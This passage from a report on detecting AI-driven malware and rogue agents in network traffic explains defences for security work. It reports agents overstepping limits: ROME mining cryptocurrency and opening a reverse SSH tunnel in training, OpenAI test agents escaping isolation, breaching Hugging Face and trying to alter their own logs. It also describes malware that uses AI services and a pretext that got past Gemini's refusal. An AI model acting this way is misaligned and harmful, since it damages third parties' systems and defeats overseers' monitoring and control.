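None of these three studies measured false alarms on a live network. MineShark's alarm rate rose far above its laboratory figure when it ran on one. Even a classifier that recognised every request to an AI model would flag employees who use AI at work. An alarm would be stronger evidence of an unauthorised agent on a server that has no reason to use AI, but a simpler defence would be to let that server connect only to the destinations it needs.

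Better tests will need recordings of agents doing both harmless and harmful things. *ANT* (2026) is a public dataset intended for this purpose. Its tasks come from public benchmarks, and the attacks ran in isolated software environments. Harmless tasks that changed data used simulated services on the researchers' own machines, so the destinations and timing of their traffic may differ from those of an agent working over the internet.

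## Observed traffic of AI-driven malware and unauthorised agents

Few organisations have published accounts of an AI agent breaking the rules on a real network. One published case began with an alert about cryptocurrency mining.

### A mining alert from an agent in training

*Let It Flow* (2025) is a technical report by an Alibaba-affiliated team on ROME, an agent that writes software and carries out tasks on a computer. The team trained ROME partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from its score on each. During these attempts, ROME ran its own code on cloud servers.

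Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach other machines on the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected an intruder or a mistake in its rules for outgoing traffic. But the violations recurred at irregular times across different training runs, so the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its records of the agent's activity. The unexplained traffic coincided with episodes when the agent used tools and ran code, and the agent's logs showed it starting the steps that led to the connections.

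According to the paper, the agent used graphics processors intended for training to mine cryptocurrency. It also opened a reverse SSH tunnel, an outgoing encrypted connection that lets someone outside access the machine. A firewall that blocks only incoming connections doesn't stop such a tunnel. No prompt contained instructions to mine or open a tunnel, and the tasks required neither.

A defence against mining malware therefore detected an AI agent, but only because the agent was mining. If the agent had used the same processors for something else, the firewall would have had no mining traffic to flag.

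The paper doesn't give the pool, coin, wallet address or amount of traffic. Without these details, outsiders can't check whether any shares reached a pool, or whether the agent had installed a package with a hidden miner. The paper also doesn't explain how the firewall recognised mining. The firewall could have matched a known pool's address, readable Stratum messages or a traffic pattern, so the case doesn't show which of these methods works on an agent.

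The team identified the servers from the firewall's records, but needed the log of the agent's actions to find the cause. The owner of a hijacked server probably wouldn't have such a log, and could easily conclude that a person had broken in and installed a miner.

### OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's report, *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, lists what the company noticed and when.

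| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What OpenAI did next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent with forbidden internet access, and messages between agents on an internal server | Not stated |
| 27 June | An alert about a port sweep, in which a machine tests many others for open ports | Traced it to a cybersecurity test and let the test continue |
| 5 July | An alert after heavy agent traffic had made the internal server unavailable | Took the server offline, revoked credentials and restricted access |
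| 19 July | An alert about unusual identity-related requests | Investigated and stopped the tests |
| 20 July | Stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Contacted Hugging Face and linked the two investigations |

Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. They broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. The alert that led OpenAI to the agents came 11 days after they had regained internet access, six days after the break-in ended, and almost eight weeks after an internal team had first seen an agent with forbidden access.

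Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response. The technical alerts worked better than the decisions that followed, since staff investigated the port sweep and correctly traced it to the test.

Hugging Face had meanwhile detected the attack from its own records. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the company disclosed the attack on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent, but didn't know who was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and still couldn't identify the model.

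The companies made the connection by comparing records. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found. Its investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's internal server and an outside account that the agents used for storage. Neither company could have established the link as quickly from its own traffic alone.

In OpenAI's timeline, staff noticed a port sweep, an overloaded server and unusual identity requests, all of which could also come from a human intruder. None of the alerts concerned traffic to an AI model. OpenAI expected that traffic because it was running the models itself.

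A sensor on OpenAI's internet connection would also have missed the agents' messages to each other, because those messages stayed on the internal server. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' coordination during six days at OpenAI. They did the work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, with a researcher from Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents, each in a separate environment, used the message board, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary.

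Some agents also tried to alter the logs of their own actions, but OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it found changed the copies its monitors receive. Flow records are similarly protected if separate equipment collects them, because an agent that controls one machine can't edit them from there.

In September 2026, the Press Trust of India reported that another OpenAI agent had got past the company's DNS filtering during training.

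### Malware that contacts an AI service

ROME and OpenAI's agents chose their own actions. Most of the AI malware that researchers have described is simpler, because a programmer decides in advance when the malware contacts a model and what it requests.

| Program | Use | Where it sent its requests | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMEHUG, also called PROMPTSTEAL | Real attacks | Hugging Face | Wrote commands for collecting files and system information |
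| PROMPTFLUX | Experimental | Google's Gemini | Rewrote the malware's code |
| QUIETVAULT | Real attacks | AI tools already on the victim's machine | Searched for passwords and keys |
| SesameOp | A real intrusion | OpenAI | Nothing |
| PromptLock | Research prototype | A server chosen by the operator | Wrote code and chose the type of attack |

Blocking LAMEHUG's access to its model leaves it with no commands to run, unless its programmer prepared it to use another service. An agent, however, may look for another route by itself. OpenAI blocked the known routes to the internet on 5 and 6 July, and its agents had found a new one by 8 July.

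LAMEHUG's victims were in the Ukrainian government. Security Affairs' *LameHug* reports that on 10 July 2025 CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, identified the phishing emails carrying it. CERT-UA linked the malware with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group that Google describes as backed by the Russian government. The Hacker News' *CERT-UA Discovers LAMEHUG Malware* (2025) reports that the malware used Alibaba Cloud's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct model through Hugging Face's API.

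Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reproduces two of the prompts, one for commands to collect system information and the other for commands to copy documents. Together they contain about 550 characters, which is less data than three of the example miner's 217-byte shares. Even with the extra data from encryption and web requests, this traffic would be too small to notice by volume.

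The traffic's destination is more useful. *Analytics Story*, a detection guide from the security software company Splunk, describes traffic to Hugging Face's API as abnormal in most companies. But the guide doesn't measure false alarms on a real network.

LAMEHUG also sent the stolen files to the attackers' own servers, according to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. A defender who knows those servers can block the theft without recognising the model requests.

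PROMPTFLUX, malware that Google identified in June 2025, has an account key for Gemini in its code. One version asks Gemini to rewrite the whole program every hour to avoid antivirus software. These requests are regular, but the timing detector that Koumar and colleagues tested on the Czech academic network needs at least ten flow records in half an hour, and hourly requests would normally produce far fewer. Google considers the malware unfinished and currently unable to compromise a victim's device or network, so PROMPTFLUX provides no evidence of how well defenders notice such requests in practice.

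QUIETVAULT would be harder to detect from the destinations of its traffic. It steals access tokens for GitHub, a site for sharing code, and NPM, a library of JavaScript packages, then uses AI programs already on the victim's machine to look for other secrets. If those programs use a hosted model, the requests go to a provider the victim already uses, probably through the victim's own account. The stolen data goes to a public page on GitHub, a site that programmers' computers ordinarily connect to.

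### An AI provider as a message service

Malware can send traffic to an AI provider without using a model. Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025) describes a backdoor (a program that gives an intruder continued access) that exchanged messages with its operator through OpenAI's Assistants API. This service let developers build custom assistants and store text with them. The operator left encrypted commands there, and the backdoor fetched them, ran them on the victim's machine and posted encrypted results.

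A network sensor would have recorded the backdoor's traffic as encrypted connections to OpenAI. The operator could change how long the backdoor waited between checks, so its traffic lacked the fixed rhythm of a miner's. A rule allowing only approved destinations would have stopped the backdoor on a server with no need for OpenAI, but a blocklist of malicious domains would not have.

Microsoft's investigators found the SesameOp backdoor in July 2025 while responding to an intrusion that had lasted several months. The evidence was on the victim's machines, where some programming tools were loading unusual software libraries. A search for other tools doing the same led the investigators to the backdoor.

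Microsoft has since published a search that lists which programs on a company's computers connect to OpenAI's API, on how many devices and on how many days. Flow records don't identify the program. A connection from a program with no AI features deserves a closer look, unlike one from a coding assistant. The search needs monitoring software on each device.

### What a provider can see and shut off

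Every request to a hosted model goes through one company, which keeps a log for each account and can revoke the account's key, much as a mining pool can ban a wallet. Hosted models might therefore seem to give defenders back the advantage they have against public mining pools.

The published cases partly support this. After Microsoft shared its findings, OpenAI disabled the key and account that it believed SesameOp's operator had used. OpenAI's records also showed that the account had made a limited number of API calls and hadn't used any models, which couldn't be determined from the victim's network traffic. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind PROMPTFLUX and used what it had learned to make Gemini better at refusing such requests.

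Providers can also learn about an attacker from the text of the requests. An Iranian group that Google calls TEMP.Zagros asked Gemini for help with a script that contained an encryption key and the domain of the group's control server. Google used both to help disrupt the group's campaign. A victim's network sensor could not have read either in an encrypted request to Gemini.

But a provider has to recognise the misuse before it can act. In the SesameOp case, the intruders had been inside the victim's network for months, and OpenAI disabled the account only after Microsoft found the malware. The messages were encrypted before they reached OpenAI, so reading them wouldn't have revealed the commands. The malware never used a model, so a filter on model requests wouldn't have caught it either.

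A provider can be misled even when it can read the requests. Google describes an attacker who asked Gemini how to find weaknesses in a hacked system and got a safety warning. The attacker then claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition, and Gemini helped. A real competitor could have sent the same messages, so the provider may need other evidence, such as the account's history, to tell the two apart.

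Revoking a key also does limited harm to an attacker. It is useful when the key is in the malware's code, as in PROMPTFLUX, because it stops the model requests from every copy until the attacker distributes a new key. But Google thinks LAMEHUG probably used stolen keys. Revoking a stolen key also cuts off its rightful owner, and the attacker can switch to another. Unlike a mining pool, the model provider holds no earnings that the attacker would lose.

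OpenAI's incident is a stronger test of central control, because the company had the models, the agents' action logs and the network alerts. Even so, it didn't link its agents to Hugging Face until 20 July. A review system from OpenAI's products wasn't running during the tests. OpenAI later ran it on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. The company ran this experiment itself, with hindsight, but the result suggests that the logs contained enough information for an earlier warning.

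Once OpenAI knew what had happened, it could shut the model down centrally because the model was internal and its weights had never been public. By 23 July, it had reported shutting down all work with the model family responsible for most of the attack and had locked away the weights. On 29 July, it found and shut down one more version that had been running with little traffic.

### What fails when the weights are local

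Nobody can withdraw an open model's weights once people have downloaded them, and PromptLock shows how an attacker could exploit this.

In August 2025, the security company ESET announced PromptLock as the first AI-powered ransomware, malware that encrypts files and demands payment. Two days later, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, ESET learned that PromptLock was a research prototype from New York University. Security Boulevard's *NYU Scientists Develop, ESET Detects First AI-Powered Ransomware* (2025) quotes ESET's conclusion that it was a proof of concept and not malware used by criminals.

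The researchers had described their work the same month in *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025), which tested a program that passes through four fixed stages, from examining the machine to writing a ransom note. The model writes the code for each stage, corrects it when it fails, and decides whether to steal, encrypt or destroy the files. PromptLock therefore falls between LAMEHUG and an agent, because the model makes some of the decisions but a programmer set the order of the tasks.

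In Raz and colleagues' experiments, the model ran on a separate machine with two graphics processors, and the infected machine sent it requests over a local network. The two models they tested took up about 14 GB and 65 GB. ESET's first announcement described the model as running "locally", which could suggest that the malware downloaded it. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *First AI-Powered Ransomware*, ESET explained that an attacker would connect the victim's network to a remote server with the model already loaded, which avoids a download of many gigabytes.

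The infected machine would then be much like a miner behind a proxy, because it would depend on a server that isn't on any list of commercial AI providers.

Raz and colleagues chose open models partly because commercial providers would block the requests and might revoke the key or suspend the account. This suggests that these measures are a real obstacle, but that a capable attacker can avoid them. If the attacker runs an open model on their own server, no provider can log the requests or revoke a key.

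If the model's weights are on the victim's machine, the malware doesn't even need to connect to the attacker's server. Blocking outgoing traffic could still stop it from stealing files, but not from encrypting or deleting them.

Some protection remains in the weights because developers train models to refuse harmful requests. In the NYU tests, the larger model often refused to extract the contents of sensitive files and succeeded in 10% to 40% of runs, depending on the type of machine, while the smaller model succeeded in 90% to 100%. This protection is weak because an attacker can choose the model that refuses less.

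How often attackers use local models is unknown. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers' growing use of AI in late 2025, but still refers to "early indicators and offensive proofs of concept". None of the malware or agents described here put a model's weights on a victim's machine, so these cases don't show whether defenders would notice the download.
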